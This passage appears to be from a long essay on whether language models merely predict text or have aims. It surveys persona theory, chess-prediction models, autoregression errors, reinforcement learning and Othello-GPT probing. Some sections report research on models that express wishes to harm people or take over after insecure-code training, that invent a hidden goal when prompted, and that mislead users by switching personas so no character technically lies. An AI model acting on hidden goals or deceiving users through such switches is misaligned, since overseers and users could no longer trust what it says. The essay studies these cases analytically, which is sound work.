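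wₛ = P(s) × Pₛ(text) ÷ Σᵣ P(r) × Pᵣ(text)

P(s) is the speaker's weight before any text has appeared, and the sum in the denominator runs over all speakers, so the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a forum post about the Moon landings comes from either a historian or someone who believes the landings were a hoax. Using invented figures, the historian starts with a weight of 0.90 and the hoax believer with 0.10. The post begins "I have spent years studying the Apollo photographs." The historian would open this way with probability 0.002 and the hoax believer with probability 0.006. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.0018 and 0.0006, so the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The next sentence is "The shadows look wrong to me," which the historian would write with probability 0.0001 and the hoax believer with probability 0.003. The products are now 0.000075 and 0.00075, so the hoax believer is ten times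 as likely as the historian.

Suppose also that at any point the historian has a 1% chance of going on to call the landings fake, and the hoax believer an 80% chance. The prediction then changes as follows:

| Text so far | Weight on the historian | Weight on the hoax believer | Chance that the next sentence calls the landings fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9% |
| First sentence | 0.75 | 0.25 | 21% |
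| Both sentences | 0.09 | 0.91 | 73% |

The same arithmetic applies if the model produced the two sentences itself, because the program adds each chosen token to the text. A model that happens to draw "The shadows look wrong to me" will probably continue as a hoax believer would, though it wasn't committed to that character at the start. Andreas illustrates this with a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabegas are". If the next word drawn is "sentient", the model has to predict what else a person who believes that would say.

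The formula fits any language model, so it doesn't show that a model contains a set of speakers and tracks their weights. For every complete document that a model could produce, we can imagine a speaker who writes only that document and whose weight is the model's probability of producing it. The mixture of these speakers has exactly the model's probabilities, even if the model is a lookup table. One of the commenters asked whether the formula was a claim about the inside of the model, about the text or about how people write, and these are different claims. To show that a model computes something like the mixture, researchers would have to match states inside it to a manageable number of recognisable speakers and then change those states, as Andreas did with his toy encyclopedia.

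Models don't always write as a coherent speaker would. Andreas gave a leading model of 2022 the opening "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", and it added that she had always made it when the narrator was a child. He counts this as a failure to infer a consistent author. We could describe the output as a mixture in which the speaker changes between sentences, but a description that flexible doesn't help us predict anything.

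### How post-training settles on one character

A chatbot's users usually meet much the same polite assistant each time. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) try to explain why in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many different characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Post-training then picks out one of them, which they call the Assistant, and fills in its personality. They don't claim the idea is new, and they name Janus, Andreas and the paper on role play among its forerunners.

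In terms of the formula, training a model to give a certain answer raises the weights of the speakers who would have given it. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The code doesn't mention such things, but someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the effect disappeared, although the code was essentially the same. An obliging programmer would also write insecure code on request, so doing so isn't evidence of malice.

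Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to train. When asked why humans crave sugar, a Claude model wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, researchers began a model's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by writing that the goal was to make paperclips. Paperclip-making is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training would have produced a real desire for it. The model seems to have given the kind of secret goal that an AI in a story might have.

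They are less sure whether the Assistant's aims are the only ones in the system. They describe a range of possibilities:

- The model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.
- The model has a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, and this mechanism pursues an aim that none of the characters has.
- The model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. People who hold this view often draw it as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a friendly mask.

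Marks and colleagues give an example of the second possibility, which is the least familiar. A model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies. Or it might simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever somebody mentions the Olympics. Bob doesn't know who won, and Alice never gets the question, so no character lies. But the user is misled as reliably as if Alice had lied. If models work this way, we could fully understand every character's intentions and still miss what the system is doing.

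### Predicting an aim and having one

People often represent aims that they don't share. A novelist working on a chapter may plan how her murderer would get the poison, who might see him and what he would do then, without intending to kill anyone. A crime forecaster who predicts which house a burglar will choose next has to think about what burglars want, but he uses the prediction to send police to stop the burglary. In both cases, the represented aim guides reasoning about means, which is part of what Bratman says intentions do, but it doesn't guide the person's own conduct.

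So representing an intention is not the same as having one. But the novelist is not a murderer only because nothing carries out her predictions. Suppose that the forecaster's program predicts a burglar's next movement, and that somebody connects it to a robot which carries out each predicted movement and sends back what its camera sees. The program predicts that the burglar would try the window, so the robot tries it. The window is locked, so the program predicts that the burglar would go round to the back door, and the robot goes there. The represented aim now controls what the robot does, and the robot works around obstacles until it has stolen the silver, even though the program is only predicting what a burglar would do.

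Anscombe describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if both have butter and the man comes home with margarine, the detective's list is wrong, whereas the shopper has bought the wrong thing. A prediction is like the detective's list, and an intention is like the shopper's. If an agent writes that the tests will pass and they fail, it could revise the sentence or the program. If it keeps revising the program, it is treating passing the tests as something to bring about.

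Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, think predictors and agents differ mostly in degree. They draw on active inference, the neuroscientific theory that brains constantly work to reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense. A brain can do this by changing its prediction or by acting so that the prediction comes true. On this theory, raising an arm is roughly predicting that it will go up and then moving it until it does. If that is right, intending is a kind of predicting, and "it's just predicting" would not distinguish a language model from a person.

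Active inference is only one theory of the brain, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that language models differ from brains in an important way. A model's outputs affect the world, for instance when people follow its plans, but in 2023 a model received little information about those effects, through channels such as web search and feedback within a conversation. An agent that reads the results of its own commands gets much more of this feedback while it works, although its weights usually don't change. Kulveit and colleagues expected that if developers also fed the effects of a model's actions back into its training, the model would learn to change the world to fit its predictions. That aim would belong to the predictor rather than the character, unlike the robot burglar's aims, which are all the burglar character's.

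The robot burglar might still differ from a real one, because intentions change with reasons for and against doing something, while predictions change with evidence about what somebody will do. Suppose the program reads a report that most of the city's burglars have lately given up halfway. It may then predict that the burglar will put down the bag and leave, so the robot leaves. A real burglar has no reason to abandon the silver merely because other burglars have given up. If a system drops its aims when it receives evidence of this kind, it is following a prediction about someone else. If it doesn't, the claim that its aims are only predicted becomes harder to defend.

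### Two chess programs that predict people

Chess is a useful test case because it is clear what the players are trying to do. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) describe Maia, a program they built with two colleagues to predict what people will play. Most chess programs look for the move most likely to win, whereas Maia looks for the move that a person of a given strength is most likely to make.

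The team used games from Lichess, a free chess website that rates its players. The average rating at the time was 1525, and 5% of players were below 1000. The team trained nine versions of Maia, each on games between players in a narrow range of ratings, from the 1100s to the 1900s. They took the design of the neural network from AlphaZero, a program that had learned superhuman chess by playing against itself. Maia's network predicts the next move from the position and the recent moves. Unlike AlphaZero, Maia doesn't search through the moves that might follow. The team then tested it on about 500,000 positions from each range of ratings, leaving out the opening moves, which players have often memorized, and rushed moves at the end.

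For comparison, they tested 15 versions of Stockfish, the leading conventional program, each with a different limit on how far ahead it could search. The stronger versions were better at predicting players of almost every level, so weak players don't play like a strong program with its search cut short. Maia predicted human moves much more accurately than Stockfish or Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Each version of Maia predicted best for players close to the level it had learned from.

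Maia can also play chess by making the moves it predicts. It defends its king and takes undefended pieces, so the intentional stance works on it much as it does on other chess programs. But it also makes the mistakes that players of its level make, which count as successes by the standard it was trained on. Suppose a position has a winning queen sacrifice that players rated 1100 almost never find. A player of that strength would make the move if a friend pointed it out, because she is trying to win. By its training standard, the 1100 version of Maia should give the move a low probability, however good it is. If players at that level started losing on purpose, a new Maia trained on their games would make losing moves too.

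A predictor isn't always limited to the skill level of the people it predicts. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict written records of Lichess games one character at a time. The models received no rules, picture of the board or reward for winning. The researchers started with about a billion games and kept only those by players rated below 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

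At a temperature of 0.001, where the program nearly always picks the most probable token, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues rate the first model at about 1450, still about 450 points above the best players it learned from. The third model did not outperform the players it learned from.

A model can outplay the players it learned from through a kind of majority vote. Suppose three weak players reach the same position, and each finds the good move half the time and otherwise makes a different blunder from the other two. A model that has learned from all three gives the good move a probability of 0.50 and each blunder about 0.17. It finds the good move half the time, as the players do, if it samples in proportion to these probabilities, but every time if it always takes the most probable move.

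Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor in their simplified setting can never beat the best of its teachers unless the temperature is lowered, because its results are otherwise an average of theirs. In the experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of the first model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where a blunder would have done serious harm. Lowering the temperature helps only if people make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of players rated up to 1500, and think this is probably why the third model did not play better than those players. They also say that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

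The model's apparent aim of winning is better explained by the players it copies than by a desire of its own. Those players, all rated under 1000, were trying to win, so their good moves tend to agree and their blunders don't. At a low temperature, the model favors the moves they agree on, and so plays better than any of them could. An interpretationist might say that the model itself wants to win, since we can predict its moves better by supposing that it's a fairly good player trying to win than by supposing that it copies weak ones. But the temperature is a setting in the surrounding program and doesn't alter the model's weights. It would be strange if turning it down gave the model a desire that it had lacked before.

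Stockfish chooses moves by where they lead. For Maia and the models in *Transcendence*, as far as their design goes, where a move leads matters only because it affects what people would play. So I would not expect them to choose an unpopular move because it wins.

Their networks might still have learned to look ahead in some way. To settle that, someone would have to show that the expected result of a move directly affects the choice.

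### Can a character intend anything?

Sherlock Holmes intends to catch Moriarty, but only in the stories. No one in the real world has that intention. If the Assistant is a character in the same sense, then "the Assistant wants to help" may be true in the story that the model is producing, but nobody in the real world wants to help the user. This is a serious objection, because if the model has no intentions and the character doesn't exist, then nobody has the intentions, and the view becomes a version of the sceptic's.

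Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to discuss a character's beliefs and goals even if it is risky to attribute any to the model. They are right that this helps us predict what a chatbot will do. But knowing that Holmes is vain also helps us predict what he will say in the next chapter, even though he is fictional.

A better reply is that the Assistant, unlike Holmes, can affect the world and answer questions that nobody foresaw. An agent that writes in the Assistant's voice can repair a real program, whereas Holmes has never caught a real thief and says only what Conan Doyle wrote for him. If the Assistant's answers and actions are consistent over thousands of conversations, it also has real dispositions, which Holmes lacks. Those dispositions belong to a physical system, whatever we call the character.

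The formula for the mixture makes the point more exact. If post-training gives one speaker a weight close to 1 in every context, the other terms almost vanish and

P(next | text) ≈ Pₛ(next | text)

The model's probabilities are then the speaker's, so "the model predicts what the Assistant would do" and "the model does what the Assistant would do" no longer imply different behaviour. Something similar can happen to people. A shy woman who acts confident at her first job, and keeps it up at work and at home for thirty years, has become confident, even if she remembers when it was an act.

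How far this applies to actual models depends on how stable the character is, and the evidence is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual formatting of a conversation, it treated the request as a line in a code file and continued the file instead of writing a poem. A person who wanted to help would be unlikely to stop wanting to because the request lacked that formatting. Here the Assistant seems to be one of many speakers the model can write as, and the model produces a different kind of text when the cues for the Assistant are missing.

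A second test suggests the opposite. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means a harmless problem about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result, so the model has to predict the user's words rather than the Assistant's. A good predictor should give heads and tails about the same probability. The model gave heads 88% and tails 1%. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, including some where tails meant the pleasant task. Before post-training, the model typically gave each result about 50%.

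Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters. All three are compatible with the result, but each implies that the model isn't a neutral predictor of what people would write. The case for saying that the preferences belong only to a character weakens as they turn up more often in text that isn't the Assistant's.

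## Whether the training objective determines what the system does

The training objective doesn't settle what a model does. For example, a model that predicts a tossed coin will land the way its assistant character would like predicts coin tosses poorly. Its developers first trained it to predict text, but it now does something a little different. The training objective could still be good evidence about the model, just as a person's training as an accountant is evidence about how she will read an annual report.

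### Play-Doh and WD-40

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski and colleagues argue that post-training gives a model a new function. On their account, a thing's function is what its makers designed it to do, and they illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds to suit them, so it became a toy. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the manufacturer has hardly changed the basic product, so on this account it is still a water displacer.

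A thing gets a new function when it is redesigned for a new purpose, not when it is merely used for one. Post-training redesigns a language model to answer questions and give advice, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is no longer just a next-token predictor. By the same standard, a model fresh from pretraining is like WD-40. The model's function is still prediction, even though someone may get useful answers out of it with a clever prompt.

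This is a good reason to call a chatbot a question-answerer, but it isn't much evidence of what goes on inside one. A thing's function can change while the thing itself stays much the same, as Play-Doh's did when it became a toy. WD-40 loosens stiff hinges, whatever its makers intended. Similarly, a system might understand text even though that isn't its function, or it might have the function of answering questions without understanding them, as a bank's recorded telephone menu does.

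Their second argument comes from biology. According to the gene's-eye view, which George Williams put forward in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularized, natural selection works only on genes. One difficulty is that some stretches of DNA, called selfish genetic elements, spread by making extra copies of themselves even when this damages the genome around them. To explain this, we have to consider selection on both the element and the whole genome, because the two favor different outcomes. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, whose interactions with their environment affect which replicators survive.

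Grzankowski and colleagues compare tokens to genes. A model produces text one token at a time, but to explain why the result is a sensible paragraph, we also need to mention the relations among tokens that the model has learned. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice would both predict tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why only the first could identify who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s.

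A sceptic could attribute this difference to the text each model learned from, without appealing to anything beyond prediction. The biological case is stronger, because an element can benefit while the genome is harmed, and Grzankowski and colleagues don't describe a similar conflict inside a language model. Their main sign of higher-level structure is attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, but a model uses attention to predict the next token. So the analogy shows that "it predicts the next token" leaves out much of what we want to know about how the model predicts, but we would need other evidence that the missing part is understanding.

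### Evolution and the predicting brain

Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the objection confuses the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. A monk can even use a brain that evolved to promote reproduction to choose celibacy.

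Alexander adds a second comparison. Evolution couldn't fit everything we need to know into our genes, so it gave us ways of learning. On the theory called predictive coding, which resembles active inference, the brain learns by adjusting its connections to predict the senses better. A child learns to add partly because adding is the only reliable way to predict what her teacher will say after "three plus three is". But when she does a sum years later, she is adding and not guessing at her teacher's words. Alexander's comparison has several levels:

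| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the learner | Evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | Companies, which want to make a profit |
| How the learner improves | By predicting the next report from the senses | By predicting the next token |
| What it learns | Facts about tigers, methods of arithmetic | Much the same, in Alexander's view |
| How it encodes some of this | Doughnut-shaped patterns of brain activity that track location | Spirals in six dimensions that track the position in a line of text |

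In the second row, people are predictors too. In the third, Alexander argues, neither people nor models are.

He admits that the comparisons are inexact. Evolution corresponds to the companies, not to next-token prediction, so the monk example skips a level, though he thinks it may be better for teaching. He also calls predicting sense data a very close but not exact analogue of predicting tokens.

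The comparison with the brain has further problems. If prediction is only part of how people learn, people are not predictors in the way that models are. People and models also predict different things. Someone who wrongly expects a tiger to stay where it is can get bitten, whereas a model trained on text only finds out what people wrote about tigers. Alexander leaves the difference between tokens and sense data for another essay. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that people also have motives for saying things, and evaluate what they are about to say before they say it. Evolution gave us hunger and fear as well as a capacity to learn, and pretraining gives a model no obvious equivalent of hunger or fear. So even if the comparison is right about thinking, it may not extend to wanting or intending.

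The same evolutionary pressure to survive and reproduce led to humans, who can do mathematics, and jellyfish, which have no brain, so we can't tell from that pressure alone what sort of mind an animal has. Alexander's claim that a model's inner processes resemble ordinary thinking therefore needs evidence beyond the model's training objective.

### Predicting people and imitating them

Some people also expect the objective to limit models because a model that only learns to write as people write would never need an ability that people lack. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, rejected this argument when Patel put it to him in *Ilya Sutskever*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, gave the fullest reply in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023).

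Predicting text can be much harder than imitating it, because a predictor has to give a high probability to the words somebody actually wrote, while an imitator only has to produce text that could pass for human writing. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Its author picked 89 and 97, multiplied them and typed "8633, 89, 97". An imitator can also start by picking any two primes and multiplying them. But a predictor given only "8633" has to work out which primes give that product. For large enough numbers, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer.

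Yudkowsky thinks a lot of ordinary text is like this. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment. Its authors may also have spent days on a paragraph that a model has to predict word by word. People also make mistakes, and predicting which mistake someone will make takes different abilities from making it. An actress who knew a careless man well could play him, blunders included, without being careless herself.

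Sutskever's best-known example is a detective novel, which he described in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the name. The better a model predicts the next word, Sutskever said, the better it understands the book. He called text a projection of the world, so learning to predict it well means learning about the people and events behind it. Models trained only on text, for instance, could still learn that red is more like orange than blue.

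Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, a student asks a physics professor something new, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. A model that could predict the answer the first time it appeared would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

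Readers of Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that its title claims more than the essay proves. The essay shows that the training task is prediction. To conclude that the trained models are predictors is to infer what a system does from how it was trained, as the "just predicting" objection does, though Yudkowsky draws the inference to credit models with more ability, not less. Another reader questioned his claim that the models' task is harder than being a human, arguing that if brains learn by prediction, their task has no upper limit either, since nobody could predict everything they are about to see. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

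### What perfect prediction would take

The detective novel and the physics professor are examples of what a model would need to get the answer right. During training, a model only has to do better than it did before, and it can do that in easier ways. It could favour the character nobody suspects, who is often the culprit in detective novels, or rely on a plot summary it has read.

Solving the murder also makes very little difference to the training score. Suppose the novel is 100,000 tokens long, and a model that hasn't followed the plot gives each of five suspects a probability of 0.20 when the murderer is named. Its loss on the name is 1.61. A model that had solved the case could bring that close to zero, but its average loss over the whole novel would fall by only about 0.000016. It would gain much more by learning how each character talks, which helps on every page. Similar reasoning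 is useful in many other documents, so the small gains add up, and a large model trained on enough text may well learn to do some of it, but we can't work out from the objective how much it will learn.

Factoring into primes is a clearer case, because the objective rewards a model for factoring numbers of any size, but Yudkowsky says GPT obviously won't manage it for large ones. One of his readers saw no reason to think that networks of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, could ever come close to perfect prediction. Others defended the essay by pointing out that Yudkowsky doesn't claim they will. They seem to be right, but that means the essay is about what training rewards, and we can't learn from it how much a model will achieve.

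According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, Sutskever also called models' ability to generalise "inadequate" and was confused about why they did so well on benchmarks but so much worse in practice. He suggested that reinforcement learning or badly chosen training data might be the cause.

### Embers of autoregression

The training objective may still explain some of what models get wrong. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, use evolution to make almost the opposite point from Alexander's. People may get back pain partly because their upright bodies evolved from ones built for walking on four legs. The fault would be puzzling if we considered only what the body does now. Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it, and McCoy and colleagues expected that training on it would leave similar faults in language models,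 even on tasks that seem unrelated to prediction.

They reasoned from Bayes' rule. When a model turns an input into an output,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well the output fits the input, and the second is how common such an output is in general. One simple cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Only one sentence fits a given coded message, so the second factor shouldn't matter. But a model that decodes imperfectly will give some probability to several sentences, which gives the more common ones an advantage. When GPT-4 was asked to decode a message that begins "Sorry, Annathon writes", it produced "Sorry, Annabeth writes". Suppose, with invented figures, that its imperfect decoding favours "Annathon" by ten to one, but "Annabeth" is fifty times as common in text. "Annabeth" is then five times as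 probable overall. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's mistakes should look as if it calculated these two factors, not that it actually does.

To test this, they took 100 sentences from an online news service and made two less probable versions of each. They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled most of the words in the result:

- "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
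- "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

Anyone who can move a letter back 13 places can decode all three by the same method. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks in all, and also compared common tasks with rare ones that are no more complicated. Some of GPT-4's results were:

| Task | Common or probable version | Accuracy | Rare or improbable version | Accuracy |
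|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Shuffled words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is a probable sentence | 97% | Answer is an improbable one | 53% |
| Decode ordinary sentences | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Spell a word from a list | Use first letters | 76% | Use second letters | 3% |
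| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it are all over the internet. The last two rows are useful to compare because, in a large collection of web text, alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as its reverse, while ascending and descending order come up about equally often. GPT-4 did equally well on ascending and descending order.

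GPT-4's poor performance on ciphers with a shift of 2 is the strongest evidence against the view that it understood ciphers. It decoded shifts of 1 and 3 about four times out of five, and people who can decode those can also decode a shift of 2. If understanding is an ability that carries over to new cases, GPT-4 did not understand these ciphers.

The way models receive text doesn't seem to explain why GPT-4 handles a shift of 3 better than a shift of 2. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues say that models have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens and not as letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. But GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of the 1,000 single-token words on which McCoy and colleagues tested it, and a shift of 2 requires no better access to letters than a shift of 3.

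McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models are incapable of the rare tasks. They mostly asked models for an immediate answer, and models often do better when they can work step by step. GPT-4 still correctly reversed more than half of the lists whose answers were improbable. It couldn't have done that by producing whatever sentence was most common, so the results also count against a simple version of the objection.

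Even so, they recommend regarding a model that does mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems", which makes it more like WD-40 than Play-Doh. They acknowledge that post-training might matter too, but guess that pretraining matters more because it takes much longer.

### After training to reason

A year later, the same team tested that guess on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*). The model decoded 92% of the messages correctly when the answers were most probable but only 47% when they were least probable. It also tended to produce more reasoning tokens before an improbable answer.

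The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. o1 scored 100% at spelling a word from first letters and 99.9% at spelling one from second letters, a task on which GPT-4 had scored 3%. Some of the gap returned on harder tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

OpenAI hasn't published the details of how o1 works, and o1 may differ from GPT-4 in other ways, so we can't be sure that learning to reason accounts for the whole improvement. But McCoy and colleagues concluded that a complete explanation of a system has to cover every kind of training it has had, which is close to the argument from Play-Doh. They also suggest letting models run Python code. An agent can write and run a short program that moves letters back two places, and the program is equally accurate on probable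 and improbable sentences.

The preview of o1 dates from September 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to how often the newest models make these mistakes. The original reason for expecting pretraining to dominate may also have weakened. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* considers the possibility that reinforcement learning already uses about as much computing power as pretraining. Even if a model still makes these mistakes, that doesn't show that it only predicts, because the mistakes could be left over from pretraining.

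### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares think reinforcement learning makes a difference in kind. Once training rewards success at a task and not just matching existing text, a model's outputs have what *If Anyone Builds It* calls "a quality of steering". Suppose ChatGPT has begun a dirty joke. It may be able to predict that the joke will most likely end in a swear word, but it often switches to another punchline because its training discouraged swearing. The most probable word and the rewarded word differ here, a conflict that was absent from the comparison with genes. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly guesses that o1 reasons better partly because its training maximised reward as well as reducing prediction errors.

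Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that training for prediction alone would eventually produce steering. They argue that a good predictor has to direct its attention to the relevant parts of a problem, and that sometimes the best way to predict is to change the world, as when a scientist designs an experiment. But directing attention is very different from directing events, and a model in pretraining can't make its predictions come true, because the next token is already in the document. The case for steering is much stronger for reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on what the model produces.

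Alexander describes a common rejoinder that later training only adds layers to a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. Sutskever's account gives this some support. He told Huang that a model learns about the world in pretraining, and that the second stage communicates what we want it to be without teaching it new knowledge. One could then say that ChatGPT ends the joke cleanly because it is predicting a speaker who doesn't swear.

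For one common kind of reinforcement learning, we can state the rejoinder exactly. Developers reward good answers but also penalise the model for moving too far from the probabilities it had before. The best possible result is

P_new(answer) = P_old(answer) × exp(r ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here r is the reward for the answer, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that before this training, the joke would end in a swear word with probability 0.90 and in a clean punchline with probability 0.10. The swear word gets a reward of 0, the clean punchline gets 4, and β is 1. Training multiplies the clean punchline's 0.10 by e⁴, or about 55, which gives 5.46. Its new probability is 5.46 ÷ (0.90 + 5.46), or about 0.86. An answer that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward, so in this sense reinforcement learning only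 reshapes a predictor.

This is a weak limitation, because even a program that types letters at random gives every possible text some probability. With suitable rewards, the same formula would turn it into a program that writes correct proofs, and "just random typing" would be a poor description of that program.

The formula also makes the idea of steering more precise. To give whole answers their new probabilities, a model has to raise or lower the probability of each token according to the rewards of the answers that could follow. Opening lines that leave room for a clean punchline therefore become more likely from the start. Maia, the chess program that predicts human moves, isn't trained to favour a move because it leads to a win.

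Real training may fall well short of this, just as pretraining falls short of perfect prediction. A model could learn to avoid swear words because training made them less likely in every joke, without internally representing how the joke will end. This habit would often look like steering toward an ending. Researchers could distinguish the two by changing where a familiar step leads and checking whether the model still takes it, or by looking inside the model for a representation of the ending before the model reaches it.

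## Whether predictors represent what they predict: evidence from inside models

When a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which, unlike its weights, differ for each text. Activations aren't labeled, so it is hard to tell whether any of them represent, for example, how a joke will end. Anyone who claims that a network represents something has to say what a set of activations must do to count as a representation, and then show that some of them do it.

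### Five conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from philosophical theories of mental representation and argue that language models meet every one. The evidence they cite includes the following:

| Condition | What it requires | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state goes with the thing it represents, as smoke goes with fire. | A simple program can estimate from the activations of Llama 2 where a city is or when an event happened. |
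| Causal effect | The state makes a difference to what the system does. | By editing activations, researchers have found states that models use to keep track of singular and plural. |
| Reasoning | States lead to one another in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. | GPT-4 considers an object's structure, use and original purpose when judging whether it is a mop, much as people do. |
| Structure | Relations among the states mirror relations among the things. | After seeing number codes for shades of red, GPT-3 could work out codes for shades of blue. |
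| Selection | Something like evolution gave the state its job. | Training keeps the changes to a model's weights that lower the loss. |

Some of these conditions are much easier to meet than others. Almost anything carries information about its causes, as a puddle does about last night's rain. Structure alone does not determine what a state is about, as Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge, because different things can share a structure. A map of one town's street grid might also fit another town.

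The evidence about structure is still striking, because GPT-3 had learned only from text. In a related test, it had to give the direction of a 1 in a grid of zeros. After examples that covered only north and east, it could also answer for south and west. It coped when the researchers rotated the grid so that the usual direction words no longer fitted, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers. The mop test is weaker evidence about what is inside a model, because the researchers saw only GPT-4's answers. They didn't conclude that it had a causal model of mops.

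The causal condition is the hardest to meet by accident, and the best-known experiment on it used a board game.

### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and turn over any opposing discs they trap. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, yet the moves the model favoured were nearly always legal.

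Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a separate program that uses only the network's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time.

On its own, this doesn't show that Othello-GPT kept track of the board. The moves determine the position, so a probe that had learned the rules in its own training could work out the board even if the activations only preserved the list of moves.

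To rule this out, the researchers changed the activations and checked the network's predictions. As a simplified example, suppose one number is 1 when a certain square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. A researcher runs the network on a game in which the square is black, changes the 1 to −1 and lets the network continue. If the network does not use the number, the predicted moves should stay the same. If it uses the number to keep track of the square, its predictions should shift to moves that would be legal if the disc were white. Othello-GPT's predictions shifted in this way, even when the edited board was one that no legal game could reach.

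Reading information off a network's activations shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Changing the activations can show that the network does use it, so this kind of experiment provides stronger evidence. However, a very large change can put a network into a state it would never normally be in, so the best experiments make small changes that have specific, predictable effects.

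Later work made the Othello result more convincing. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results, so it can't do much computation. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes, which had done badly at telling black discs from white, did well at telling whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as a weakness of probes, because the result depends on how the researcher describes the board. That is a fair worry when a probe finds nothing, but when a linear probe succeeds, it is hard to argue that the probe worked out the board itself.

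The experiment refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict sequences can't represent what produces them. It is weaker evidence on whether such a network can represent physical things. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar, which allows some moves and forbids others. A network could master them without representing anything outside the game.

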